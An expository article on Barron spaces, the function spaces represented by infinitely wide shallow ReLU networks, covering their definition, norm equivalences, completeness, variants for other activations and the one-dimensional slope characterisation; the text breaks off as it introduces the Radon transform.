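# Barron spaces: the functions that infinitely wide shallow neural networks represent

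## Shallow networks and the question Barron spaces answer

A Barron space is a set of functions that a neural network with one hidden layer can represent with finite total weight when the number of neurons may grow without limit. Every function in the space has a Barron norm, the smallest total weight with which such a network can represent it. The norm bounds how many neurons a finite network needs to approximate the function, and how many data points it takes to learn the function from examples. The theory belongs partly to approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that approximates complicated functions with simple ones, and partly to the statistics of machine learning.

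### One neuron, one fold

A shallow network, which many papers call a two-layer network, takes in d numbers x = (x_1, …, x_d) and returns a single number:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + a_2 σ(w_2·x + b_2) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m)

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It has a list of d inner weights w_i, a bias b_i and an outer weight a_i, so the network has N = (d + 2)m parameters. The product w_i·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The activation σ is a fixed function of one variable, and without it the sum would be a single linear function. Early work mostly used sigmoidal activations, which level off at 0 on the left and at 1 on the right. Most of the theory of Barron spaces uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0).

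With two inputs, one can picture the output of a ReLU neuron as a sheet of paper over the plane. Take σ(x_1 + x_2 − 1). On the origin's side of the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 the sheet lies flat at height 0. Past the line it climbs at a constant slope, reaching height 1 at the point (1, 1) and height 3 at (2, 2). So the neuron folds the sheet once, along a straight line. The inner weights turn the line, the bias slides it sideways, and the outer weight decides how steeply the flap rises or drops. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, trace this picture to Leo Breiman, who in 1993 called such functions hinge functions. (E is a complete surname, that of the mathematician Weinan E, who co-wrote much of the theory.)

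More neurons make more creases. With one input, three neurons are enough for a tent: σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, drops back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. With two inputs this construction fails, because each crease runs across the whole plane. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, show that the slope jumps by the same amount all along a crease. A shallow ReLU network with two or more inputs therefore cannot be zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere. Ten creases can cut the plane into as many as 56 flat facets, but the facets are far from independent.

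Nearly everything that follows depends on ReLU being homogeneous, meaning that σ(λz) = λσ(z) for every λ > 0. For example, doubling w and b and halving a leaves the neuron's function unchanged. Neither the outer weight nor the inner weights alone can therefore measure a neuron's size, but the product of |a| and the length of (w, b) can. We can also rescale every neuron so that (w, b) has length 1 and |a| alone measures its size. Sigmoidal activations do not allow this rescaling.

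### What universal approximation leaves out

The oldest question about shallow networks is which functions they can approximate. George Cybenko showed in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989) that networks of this form can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube uniformly, meaning that the largest error anywhere on the cube can be made as small as one likes. This is the universal approximation theorem. Leshno, Lin and colleagues showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993) that, for any locally bounded and piecewise continuous activation σ, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

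One half of that is easy. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then every sum of neurons is again a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons one adds. For the other half, take one input and a smooth σ. The difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two neurons, and as h shrinks it approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b). Repeat this k times, set w = 0, and what remains is x^k times a constant. Because σ is not a polynomial, some choice of b makes the constant nonzero. Shallow networks can therefore imitate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's classical theorem polynomials come close to every continuous function. Leshno and colleagues then reduce many inputs to one, and treat activations with kinks or jumps by smoothing them first.

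This argument doesn't limit the number of neurons needed for a given target or, less obviously, the size of the weights. The outer weights in the quotient are 1/h and −1/h. To imitate x³ with h = 0.001, the network needs outer weights in the billions, whose contributions almost entirely cancel. E and Wojtowytsch explain that if a network fits its training data through cancellation between very large terms, it can be very wrong anywhere between the data points. A useful theory has to limit both the number of neurons and the size of the weights.

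Universality also doesn't distinguish networks from other approximation methods. DeVore and colleagues call it "not at all special", since polynomials, splines and wavelets have it too. Networks could differ from these methods in how fast their error falls as they grow.

### Sizes, errors and measures

A rate of approximation depends on what "close" means. A norm assigns each function f a single number ‖f‖ that measures its size. The norm is zero only for the zero function, it doubles when the function doubles, and the norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms. The distance between f and g is ‖f − g‖. A function space is a collection of functions that is closed under addition and rescaling, with a norm that is finite for every function in it. Which functions count as large depends on the norm. The function 0.001·sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 0.001 in height, but its slope reaches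 1,000, so it is small in a norm that measures height and large in one that measures steepness.

The usual measure of error in learning from data is the L2 error under a data distribution P, which describes how likely each input is. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared gap between f and g over inputs drawn from P. If a network is off by 1 on one per cent of the inputs and exact on the rest, its uniform error is 1 and its L2 error is 0.1. If P puts equal weight on n training points and none elsewhere, the squared L2 error is the mean squared training error.

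The other piece of vocabulary is the measure. A probability measure spreads a total mass of 1 over some set, in lumps or smoothly, and integrating a function against it means taking a weighted average. A signed measure may also place negative mass, and its total variation is what one gets by adding up all the masses without their signs. A shallow network fits this language well. Put a lump of mass a_i at the point (w_i, b_i), for every neuron, and call the resulting signed measure μ. Then, as DeVore and colleagues write it (apart from a constant),

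f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b).

Two neurons with outer weights 3 and −2 give a measure with total mass 1 and total variation 5. The mass can also be spread out smoothly, in which case the integral describes a network with infinitely many neurons, and the total variation can still be finite.

### The curse of dimensionality

Classical approximation theory assumes that the target function is smooth. If a function on the d-dimensional unit cube has s bounded derivatives, we can divide the cube into k^d cells of width 1/k and fit a polynomial of degree below s in each. By Taylor's theorem, the error in each cell is of order (1/k)^s. Each cell has its own coefficients, so the number of parameters N grows like k^d and the error falls like N^(-s/d). E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, give this as the typical rate for polynomials,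 piecewise polynomials and truncated Fourier series.

The rate worsens as d grows because d is in the exponent. If the constant in front is 1, the rate gives N = 10^(d/s) for an error of 0.1.

| Inputs d | N for error 0.1, one derivative | N for error 0.1, two derivatives | Factor in N to halve the error, one derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^50 | about 10^30 |

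The number of parameters or data points needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Even a greyscale image of ten by ten pixels has d = 100. Assuming that the function has two derivatives instead of one greatly reduces the number needed, but it is still too large to be practical.

Sampling at points other than a grid does not improve this rate. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) surveys the smallest worst-case error that any method can reach from n function values, with any choice of sample points and any rule for filling in the rest. For functions of bounded slope, that error also falls only like n^(-1/d). Even infinite smoothness does not remove the difficulty. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski considered functions whose partial derivatives of every order stay below 1. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters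 in High Dimensions* (2010) recounts their result that fewer than 2^(d/2) samples (for even d) leave the worst-case uniform error the same as with no samples. For d = 100, one needs at least about 10^15 samples to improve on guessing zero.

These statements are about classes of functions. A smoothness class in a hundred dimensions contains so many different functions that we can't distinguish them all with a small set of numbers. Avoiding the curse of dimensionality therefore requires a different assumption about the target function.

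### A space for each method

Approximation theorists' standard practice is to choose a function space that suits the approximation method. For splines, which are piecewise polynomials joined smoothly, they use Sobolev and Besov spaces. A Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have finite average size. Besov spaces extend the scale to fractional s by measuring how quickly differences such as f(x + h) − f(x) shrink with h. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, point to two kinds of theorem that support this choice. A direct theorem guarantees that piecewise polynomials approximate every function in the space at a certain rate. An inverse theorem guarantees that any function they approximate at that rate lies in the space. Together, these theorems mean that the space consists, roughly, of the functions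 that splines approximate well. For kernel methods, which fit data with weighted sums of a fixed similarity function, the matching spaces are reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces.

Smoothness is the wrong measure of how many parameters a shallow network needs to represent a function. A single ReLU neuron has a bounded first derivative, but its slope jumps at the crease, so it has no second derivative there in the classical sense. With 100 inputs, the table lists 10^100 parameters for functions of that smoothness, but a shallow network represents this neuron exactly with 102.

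The function space that matches shallow networks is built by letting the width grow while keeping the total size of the weights below a fixed bound, and collecting the limits. The networks with m neurons do not form a vector space, because the sum of two of them can need 2m neurons. Allowing every finite width fixes this, but if we then add all uniform limits without bounding the weights, we get every continuous function, by the universal approximation theorem, and the space is no longer specific to shallow networks. E and Wojtowytsch describe the space obtained with the bound as the largest function space that shallow networks approximate well with suitably controlled parameters.

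The norm of this space matters more than it would in classical theory. E, Ma and Wu observe that in high dimension the best rate one can hope for is that of Monte Carlo sampling, where the error of an average over n random draws falls like 1/√n. If several good methods all reach this rate, one has to compare them by which functions have a small norm for each method.

### How the space got its name

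Andrew Barron, a statistician then at the University of Illinois, asked how the error depends on the number of neurons, m. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993), he proved that it falls like m^(-1/2) in every dimension for functions that satisfy a certain condition on their Fourier transform. He offered this class only as "a first step" and expected that others might better describe the abilities of networks. One shortcoming is that every function in the class has a continuous slope, so the class excludes the tent above, which three ReLU neurons reproduce exactly.

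Later work started from the network instead of the Fourier transform. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014), Francis Bach represented functions by signed measures over the inner weights and defined a function's norm as the smallest total variation of any measure that represents it. Approximation theorists already knew this as the variation norm. A network's output depends nonlinearly on each w_i and b_i, but it is linear in the measure μ. Fitting μ to data under a squared loss, with a penalty on its total variation, is therefore the convex problem the title refers to. Every local minimum is global, but there are infinitely many unknowns.

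E, Ma and Wu (2018) introduced the name in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*. They called the natural function space for shallow networks the Barron space "to honor the pioneering work that Barron has done". Barron had not defined this space, and in their 2021 paper they note that their norm differs from the one in his original papers. They also report that for ReLU their space and Bach's are the same, with equal norms.

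The terminology has not settled yet. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) still calls Barron's Fourier integral the "Barron norm". *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) uses "Barron space" for the ReLU space of E, Ma and Wu, and notes that other authors call this the "representational" Barron space to distinguish it from the "spectral" one defined by the Fourier condition.

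## How the Barron space and its norm are defined

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

To let the width grow, it helps to write the network as an average instead of a sum:

f_m(x) = (1/m) [a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m)]

This form covers the same functions as before, because multiplying every outer weight by m cancels the 1/m. The average depends only on which triples (a, w, b) occur and how often, so we can describe the network by its empirical distribution π_m, which puts probability 1/m on each of the m triples. The output at x is then the expected value of aσ(w·x + b) when we draw (a, w, b) from π_m.

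Nothing in that description requires m to be finite. For any probability distribution π over triples, let

f_π(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dπ(a, w, b) = E_π[a σ(w·x + b)].

This is an integral representation of the function f_π. If π consists of finitely many equal lumps, we are back at an ordinary network.

The path norm of a finite network is the average of |a_i|(|w_i| + |b_i|) over its neurons (or the sum, if the network is a sum), where |w| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The name comes from another way to compute it, which is to multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input through a neuron to the output, then add up the products. The bias counts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. For a general π, the average becomes the expectation E_π[|a|(|w| + |b|)].

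### One function, many representations

Many different π give the same function, and their costs can differ. For example, if π gives each neuron (a, w, b) and its reflection (−a, w, b) equal mass, the two cancel and the function is zero, but the cost can be as high as we like. E and Wojtowytsch point out that training usually begins this way: practitioners draw the initial weights so that a and −a are equally likely, and in the limit of infinite width the network outputs zero everywhere at a positive cost.

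ReLU adds another redundancy, because z = σ(z) − σ(−z) for every z. We can write the function x + 1 as σ(x + 1) − σ(−x − 1), or as σ(x) − σ(−x) + σ(1), where the last term is a neuron with w = 0 and b = 1. With two inputs, rotation can give still more representations. On the unit disk, x_1² + x_2² has a representation in which every crease is parallel to one of the axes. Rotating the plane doesn't change this function, so we can turn all the creases by any angle, or average over all angles, to get another representation.

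To get a number that depends only on f, E and colleagues take the cheapest representation:

‖f‖_B = inf E_π[|a|(|w| + |b|)], over all π with f_π = f on the domain.

The Barron norm of a function is this infimum, the largest number that no representation's value falls below. The Barron space consists of the functions whose Barron norm is finite. *Shallow neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems* (2025) still uses this definition unchanged.

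The infimum is positive for every function that isn't zero. From here on, the domain is the unit cube [0, 1]^d unless stated otherwise. Every input coordinate is then at most 1, so |w·x + b| ≤ |w| + |b|. Hence, for any representation of f, |f(x)| is at most the quantity being minimized, and so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_B. For example, a function that takes the value 5 somewhere on the cube has a norm of at least 5.

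The representation only has to hold on the domain, so the norm depends on the domain too. For example, |x| equals the single neuron σ(x) on [0, 1] and has norm 1 there, but on [−1, 1] it equals σ(x) + σ(−x) and has norm 2.

### The norm of x²

The function x² has no creases, so no finite ReLU network equals it on [0, 1]. An integral over neurons does:

x² = 2 ∫ σ(x − t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

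To check this, fix x. The neuron σ(x − t) is zero for t > x and equals x − t for t < x, and the integral of x − t from 0 to x is x²/2. As a parameter distribution, this is a = 2, w = 1 and b = −t, with t uniform on [0, 1]. A neuron in it has size 2(1 + t), so the cost is

2 ∫ (1 + t) dt = 2(1 + 1/2) = 3.

The norm of x² is therefore at most 3. Representing x² with the reversed neurons σ(t − x) gives a larger bound. Since (1 − x)² = 2∫σ(t − x)dt, we can write x² as (1 − x)² + 2x − 1. The three terms contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the bound, for a total of 6.

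No representation of x² has a value below 3. A neuron aσ(wx + b) contributes |a|(|w| + |b|) to this value. It bends at t = −b/w, where its slope changes by |a||w|. Its contribution equals |a||w|(1 + t), so each unit of slope change at t contributes 1 + t, whatever the sign of w. The slope of x² rises at the constant rate 2. Neurons whose slope changes cancel each other only increase the total, so the value is at least 2∫₀¹(1 + t)dt = 3.

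A finite network can approximate the integral with the same path norm. For example, the average of ten neurons with a = 2 and creases at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 is a chain of tangent lines to x². It is exact at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, its largest error is 0.0025, and its path norm is exactly 3. With m neurons, the largest error is 1/(4m²) and the path norm is still 3, whereas the outer weights in the difference quotients used to prove universal approximation grew without limit.

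### Why the exponent does not matter

The cost is the average size of a neuron, but one could equally use the root mean square or the maximum. E and colleagues define a whole family of norms,

‖f‖_p = inf (E_π[|a|^p (|w| + |b|)^p])^(1/p), for p from 1 to infinity,

where p = ∞ means the largest size of any neuron in the support of π. For a fixed π these numbers usually differ. In the representation of x² the sizes run from 2 to 4, with an average of 3, a root mean square of about 3.06 and a maximum of 4. The value never falls as p increases, so ‖f‖_1 ≤ ‖f‖_p ≤ ‖f‖_∞. After taking the infimum, however, all of them are equal. The proof turns any representation into one whose neurons all have the same size:

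1. Let f be nonzero, and choose a π that represents f at average cost C, where C is less than ‖f‖_1 + ε for some small ε.
2. Rescale every neuron. With s = |w| + |b|, replace (a, w, b) by (as, w/s, b/s). Because ReLU is homogeneous, the neuron's function stays the same. Its inner weights now lie on the unit sphere |w| + |b| = 1 and its size is simply |a|. (Neurons with s = 0 output nothing, and we can discard them.)
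3. Redistribute the mass. Multiply the mass at each neuron by |a|/C and replace its outer weight by C or −C, keeping the sign. The product of mass and outer weight is what it was, so the integral still gives f. The new masses add up to E[|a|]/C = 1, so this is again a probability distribution.
4. Every neuron now has size C. The cost is C for every p, including p = ∞, and so ‖f‖_∞ ≤ C < ‖f‖_1 + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, ‖f‖_∞ ≤ ‖f‖_1.

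For x², step 3 replaces the uniform distribution of t with the density 2(1 + t)/3, which makes larger neurons more likely, and gives every neuron the outer weight 3. The average, the root mean square and the maximum are then all 3.

The equality saves work later because the error of a randomly sampled network involves a variance, which corresponds to p = 2, while a bound on the path norms of finite networks is a bound with p = 1.

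### Four ways to write a Barron function

E and Wojtowytsch collect eight descriptions of Barron functions, which fall into four groups. All give the same space with the same norm.

| Form | f(x) | Cost to minimise | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distribution π | ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dπ(a, w, b) | ∫ \|a\|(\|w\| + \|b\|) dπ | Training, any activation |
| Function a(w, b) on the sphere, with a distribution ν of inner weights | ∫ a(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dν(w, b) | ∫ \|a(w, b)\| dν | Comparison with kernels |
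| Signed measure μ on the sphere | ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b) | Total variation of μ | Limits and existence proofs |
| Indexed neurons, θ from 0 to 1 | ∫ a_θ σ(w_θ·x + b_θ) dθ | ∫ \|a_θ\|(\|w_θ\| + \|b_θ\|) dθ | Training, neuron by neuron |

The parameter distribution π is closest to practice, because a, w and b are the numbers that training changes. Gradient descent on the weights moves π along a Wasserstein gradient flow.

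To get from there to the sphere, we rescale the neurons as in step 2. Many neurons may now share the same inner weights (w, b) but have different outer weights, so we replace those outer weights by their average, a(w, b). The absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values, so this cannot increase the average absolute value of the outer weights. It also removes reflected pairs. E and colleagues defined the space in this form in the 2018 paper where they named it. Fixing the distribution ν and fitting only the function a gives a kernel method, and the Barron space is the union of the function spaces of all these kernels.

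Multiplying a(w, b) into ν gives Bach's form, a signed measure μ whose total variation is the quantity that the norm minimizes. Conversely, a μ with total variation V gives a representation with |μ|/V as the distribution of inner weights and V or −V as the outer weight. Proofs mostly use Bach's form because the function depends linearly on μ and the sphere is compact (closed and bounded). Any sequence of measures on the sphere with bounded total variation has a subsequence that converges, in the sense that the integrals of continuous functions converge. For representations of f whose total variation approaches the norm, the limit is a representation whose total variation equals the norm, so for ReLU the infimum is a minimum. However, μ no longer records how a neuron's size is divided between a and (w, b), and gradient descent depends on that division.

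The fourth form gives each neuron a label θ between 0 and 1 in place of the numbers 1 to m. For a finite network, a_θ, w_θ and b_θ are constant on each interval of length 1/m. A single number can also label a (d + 2)-dimensional distribution of neurons. E and Wojtowytsch's proof of this resembles the way a computer can turn one uniform random number into a random vector with any distribution, by first splitting its decimal digits among the coordinates. The labelling can be highly discontinuous, even when the quantity minimized to define the norm is bounded, so this form is a poor choice for limit arguments. It is convenient for training because each neuron keeps its label as it moves. E and Wojtowytsch compare using distributions or labels to two ways of describing a fluid, by recording how much is at each place or by following individual particles.

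On a bounded domain, the Barron norm can also be described geometrically, as the variation norm. Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, start from single neurons of size 1 and their negatives, form all weighted averages of finitely many of them, and add the limits in L2. The resulting set, the closed convex hull, contains exactly the functions with Barron norm at most 1. The norm of any other function f is the smallest factor by which the set must be scaled up to contain f.

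### Completeness, and why a series of neurons is not enough

If μ_1 represents f and μ_2 represents g, then μ_1 + μ_2 represents f + g, and its total variation is at most the sum of the total variations of μ_1 and μ_2. So the Barron norm satisfies the triangle inequality. The Barron space is also complete, meaning that if the members of a sequence get arbitrarily close to each other in the norm, the sequence has a limit in the space. As a complete normed space, it is a Banach space.

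The signed-measure form makes it easy to prove that the Barron space is complete. Let M be the space of signed measures on the sphere, which is complete under the total variation norm, and let Z be the set of measures that represent the zero function. Two measures represent the same function exactly when their difference lies in Z, so each Barron function corresponds to a family μ + Z, and its norm is the smallest total variation in that family. These families form the quotient space M/Z. Z is closed because |f_μ(x)| never exceeds the total variation of μ, so if measures in Z converge to μ in total variation, f_μ is a limit of zero functions and is therefore zero. By a standard theorem, the quotient of a Banach space by a closed subspace is a Banach space, so M/Z is complete.

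The definition uses measures because infinite sums of neurons, the analogue of Fourier series, give a smaller space. E and Wojtowytsch show that the series a_1σ(w_1·x + b_1) + a_2σ(w_2·x + b_2) + … for which the sum of |a_i|(|w_i| + |b_i|) is finite form a complete space, but each function in it is either affine (a linear function plus a constant) or has a crease somewhere. The space therefore excludes x² and every other smooth function that isn't affine.

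The ten-neuron network for x² is within 0.0025 of x² everywhere, but its distance from x² in the Barron norm is 6. The slope of the difference changes in ten jumps in one direction and at a steady rate in the other. Jumps cannot cancel a steady change, so each part contributes its full 3 to the norm. A million neurons would reduce the largest error to 2.5 × 10^(-13) but leave the Barron distance at 6. The limits used to build the space therefore have to be uniform or in L2, rather than in the Barron norm.

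For the same reason, neurons that are nearly equal as functions can be far apart in the Barron norm. The neurons σ(x − 0.5) and σ(x − 0.5001) differ by at most 0.0001 on [0, 1], but their Barron distance is 1.5 + 1.5001 = 3.0001. Any two neurons with creases at different points of the interval are at least 2 apart, and there are uncountably many such neurons. The space is therefore not separable, meaning that no countable set of functions comes arbitrarily close to every member.

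### Two ways to measure the inner weights

So far |w| has been the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Many papers use the l2 norm instead, which is the Euclidean length. For a vector with d entries, the l1 norm is at least the l2 norm and at most √d times as large. The same bounds relate the Barron norms defined with each.

The function f(x) = (x_1 + … + x_100)/10 on the unit cube in 100 dimensions is a single neuron whose inner weights are all 0.1. The weight vector has l2 norm 1 and l1 norm 10. The Barron norm of f is 1 in the l2 version and 10 in the l1 version, where it cannot be less because f reaches 10 at the corner (1, …, 1). The function x_1 has norm 1 in both versions. Siegel and Xu prove that the two versions contain the same functions on a bounded domain in d dimensions, and their proof allows the norms to differ by a factor of up to order √d.

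Using the l2 norm for the weights gives a smaller Barron norm but does not necessarily improve the resulting bounds. Estimates such as |w·x| ≤ |w||x| pair each norm of the weights with a norm of the inputs: l1 with the largest coordinate, and l2 with the Euclidean length. On the unit cube, the largest coordinate is at most 1 but the Euclidean length can be √d, so the input norm can reintroduce the factor that the l2 norm removed. Comparing "dimension-free" constants from two papers therefore requires checking which pair each paper uses.

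### Other activations

The penalty |a|(|w| + |b|) relies on the activation being homogeneous of degree 1. The logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is not homogeneous, and it equals 1/2 at z = 0. A neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 would therefore have zero penalty but output a/2, so every constant function would have norm zero. For ReLU^k with k above 1, every function would have norm zero, because multiplying (w, b) by λ and dividing a by λ^k leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the penalty by λ^(1−k), which shrinks to zero as λ grows. Using |a|(|w| + |b|)^k, which matches the activation's degree, fixes this for ReLU^k.

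Counting only |a| for the sigmoid has the opposite problem, because the norm of σ(1000x) is then no larger than that of σ(x). E and colleagues object that such a norm treats simple and complicated neurons alike and so gives loose bounds for simple functions. Siegel and Xu also found that the closed convex hull of the neurons can contain functions with no integral representation. As r grows, σ(rx) approaches a step function in L2 while |a| stays at 1, so the step lies in the hull. But an integral of sigmoid neurons against a measure of finite total variation is continuous, so it can't equal the step. ReLU avoids this problem because its inner weights can always stay on the compact sphere.

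E, Ma and Wu's solution is to add 1 to the weight and minimise

E_π[|a|(|w| + |b| + 1)].

Li, Ma and Wu (2020) give the derivation in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*. They replace the activation with a small one-input ReLU network, a sum of terms α_j ReLU(β_j z + γ_j). Substituting z = w·x + b turns one neuron into several ReLU neurons with inner weights β_j w and biases β_j b + γ_j. The total path norm of these neurons is at most |a|(|w| + |b| + 1) times the path norm of the small network. The "+1" is needed because γ_j remains even when w and b are zero.

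This works if |σ″(z)|(|z| + 1) has a finite integral, which forces σ to approach a straight line on each side. All the common activations meet this condition. Li and colleagues bound the path norm of the small network by 1 for ReLU, 1.5 for the sigmoid, about 2.7 for GELU (a smoothed ReLU) and 5 for tanh. For ReLU, the extra term makes no difference, because we can replace (a, w, b) by (ta, w/t, b/t) and let t go to zero. The sum |a|(|w| + |b|) + t|a| then approaches |a|(|w| + |b|).

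E and colleagues add that without homogeneity the spaces for different p are no longer equal. This appears to be a mistake, because step 3 of the proof above only requires a neuron's output to be proportional to a. We can skip step 2, multiply the mass at each neuron by |a|(|w| + |b| + 1)/C and adjust a to compensate, which again gives every neuron size C. We do lose the compact sphere without homogeneity.

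Heeringa, Spek and colleagues (2023), in *Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions*, used the replacement of neurons to prove inclusions between Barron spaces. If σ has a continuous derivative and an integrable second derivative, every function in its Barron space also lies in the ReLU Barron space. The space for ReLU^(k+1) lies inside the one for ReLU^k, and the norm grows by a factor of at most 2^(k+1) − 1. For k = 1 this factor is 3, and x² on [0, 1] attains it, since x² is a single ReLU² neuron of norm 1 and has ReLU norm 3.

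The most general version so far is from August 2026. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, represent f by a signed measure μ over all inner weights and minimise

∫ φ(|w| + |b|) d|μ|(w, b),

where |μ| is μ with all its masses made positive. The weight φ has to be positive and non-decreasing, and it must grow at least as fast as the activation: |σ(z)| ≤ Kφ(|z|) for some constant K. These conditions are enough for a Banach space. On the unit cube they give |f(x)| ≤ K‖f‖, so only the zero function has norm zero, and the quotient argument goes through as before. The choice φ(r) = 1 + r gives the weight of E, Ma and Wu. Complex exponentials with φ(r) = (1 + r)^s, for s ≥ 1, give the spectral Barron space.

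For ReLU^k the choice of φ hardly matters. Lu and Zhang show that φ(r) = 1 + r^q gives the same space for every q ≥ k, with norms that agree up to a factor of 2, since one can rescale all the neurons to |w| + |b| = 1, where φ takes a single value. With a sine activation the weight matters a great deal. Their example is the sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of

sin(13^i πx) / (26^i π).

With φ(r) = 1 + r, the i-th neuron contributes 1/(26^i π) + 1/2^i, and the total is about 1.01. The derivative of this function is the sum of cos(13^i πx)/2^i, a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. So a space built from infinitely smooth neurons contains a function without a second derivative anywhere. With φ(r) = (1 + r)², every function in the sine space has a bounded second derivative, so the space does not contain this one.

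## Computing the norm from the function: second derivatives and the Radon transform

The Barron norm of a function is an infimum over all the networks that represent it, and it is impossible to search through them all. For x² on [0, 1], adding up the changes of slope gave the norm without a search. This method works for every function of one variable, and a more elaborate version works in any dimension.

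### One input: adding up the changes of slope

The slope of the neuron σ(x − t) jumps from 0 to 1 at t, so its second derivative is a point mass of size 1 at t and zero everywhere else. Now take a function f on [0, 1] with two continuous derivatives. Integrating f″ twice gives

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫ f″(t) σ(x − t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side is a shallow network. The constant f(0) is a neuron with w = 0, the term f′(0)x equals f′(0)σ(x) because x is never negative here, and f″(t) is the outer weight of the neuron with its crease at t. A function with creases fits the same formula if f″ is a signed measure with a point mass at each crease. The total variation of that measure equals the total variation of f′, which is the sum of all the rises and falls of the slope, with both counted as positive.

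Let N(f) = |f(0)| + |f′(0)| + the total variation of f′. A neuron σ(x − t) has |w| + |b| = 1 + t ≤ 2, so the network above shows that ‖f‖_B ≤ 2N(f). Conversely, N is at most 2 for any single neuron of size 1, and weighted averages of such neurons can't exceed 2 either, so N(f) ≤ 2‖f‖_B. The two quantities are therefore equivalent up to a constant factor, as E and Wojtowytsch prove.

The Barron space on [0, 1] consists of exactly the functions whose slope has finite total variation. A bounded slope is not enough. A zigzag with slope 1 on [1/2, 1], −1 on [1/4, 1/2], 1 on [1/8, 1/4] and so on is never steeper than 1, but its slope has infinite total variation because each of its infinitely many turns adds 2. Siegel and Xu prove the analogous result for ReLU^k, where the k-th derivative must have finite total variation.

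The hat function max(1 − |x|, 0) is a sum of three neurons, σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1). The outer weights 1, −2 and 1 are the changes in its slope at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the total variation of the slope is 4. On the whole line, a slope change at t contributes its absolute value times 1 + |t| to the Barron norm, so the hat has norm 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. On [−1, 1], only the slope change at 0 is in the interior, so the hat can be written as σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x), and its norm is 3.

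### What weight decay penalises

In practice, few people train with the Barron norm as a penalty. A much more common choice is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, study the version that leaves the biases free:

½ [(a_1² + |w_1|²) + … + (a_m² + |w_m|²)],

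where |w| is the Euclidean length, as it will be from here on. This looks quite different from a path norm, but for each neuron (|a| − |w|)² ≥ 0, and therefore

½(a² + |w|²) ≥ |a||w|,

with equality when |a| = |w|. ReLU lets us reach equality without changing the function, by replacing (a, w, b) with (a/c, cw, cb), where c = √(|a|/|w|). A neuron with a = 8 and |w| = 2, for example, has a penalty of 34. With c = 2 it becomes a neuron with a = 4 and |w| = 4, whose penalty is 16, and 16 is also the product |a||w|. The smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network can represent f is therefore the smallest sum of |a_i||w_i|, which is a path norm without the biases. For ReLU^k the matching quadratic penalty is a² + |w|^(2k), so ordinary weight decay has this property only for ReLU.

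For one input and unlimited width, Savarese and colleagues compute this smallest penalty exactly. For a function f on the whole line it is the larger of

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|,

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. The first expression is the total variation of the slope again. The second comes from the fact that two neurons, σ(x − t) and σ(t − x), have their crease at t. The function f″ determines the sum of their outer weights, but not how they share it. Moving weight from one to the other adds a multiple of x − t to the function, so the sharing affects only the linear part of f (and a constant, which the output bias can correct for free). If the second expression is no larger than the first, some way of sharing the weights gives the right linear part at no extra cost. Otherwise the linear part needs extra weight. The function f(x) =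 x has no creases at all, but representing it as σ(x) − σ(−x) costs 2. For the hat, the two expressions are 4 and 0, so the penalty is 4.

### Creases in higher dimensions

With two inputs, replacing f″ with the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives in the coordinate directions, makes the integral of the absolute value infinite even for a single neuron. The Laplacian of σ(w·x − t) with |w| = 1 is a mass spread evenly along the whole line w·x = t, which is infinitely long. Savarese and colleagues considered dividing the integral by the size of the region as the region grows, and using all the second derivatives instead of only the Laplacian. But they found a counterexample, a bump made of neurons facing in every direction, for which the normalised integral is zero although the network's total weight isn't.

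Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, solved the problem with the Radon transform. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general the set of points with w·x = t, where w is a unit vector giving its direction and t is its signed distance from the origin. The Radon transform of f is

Rf(w, t) = the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = t.

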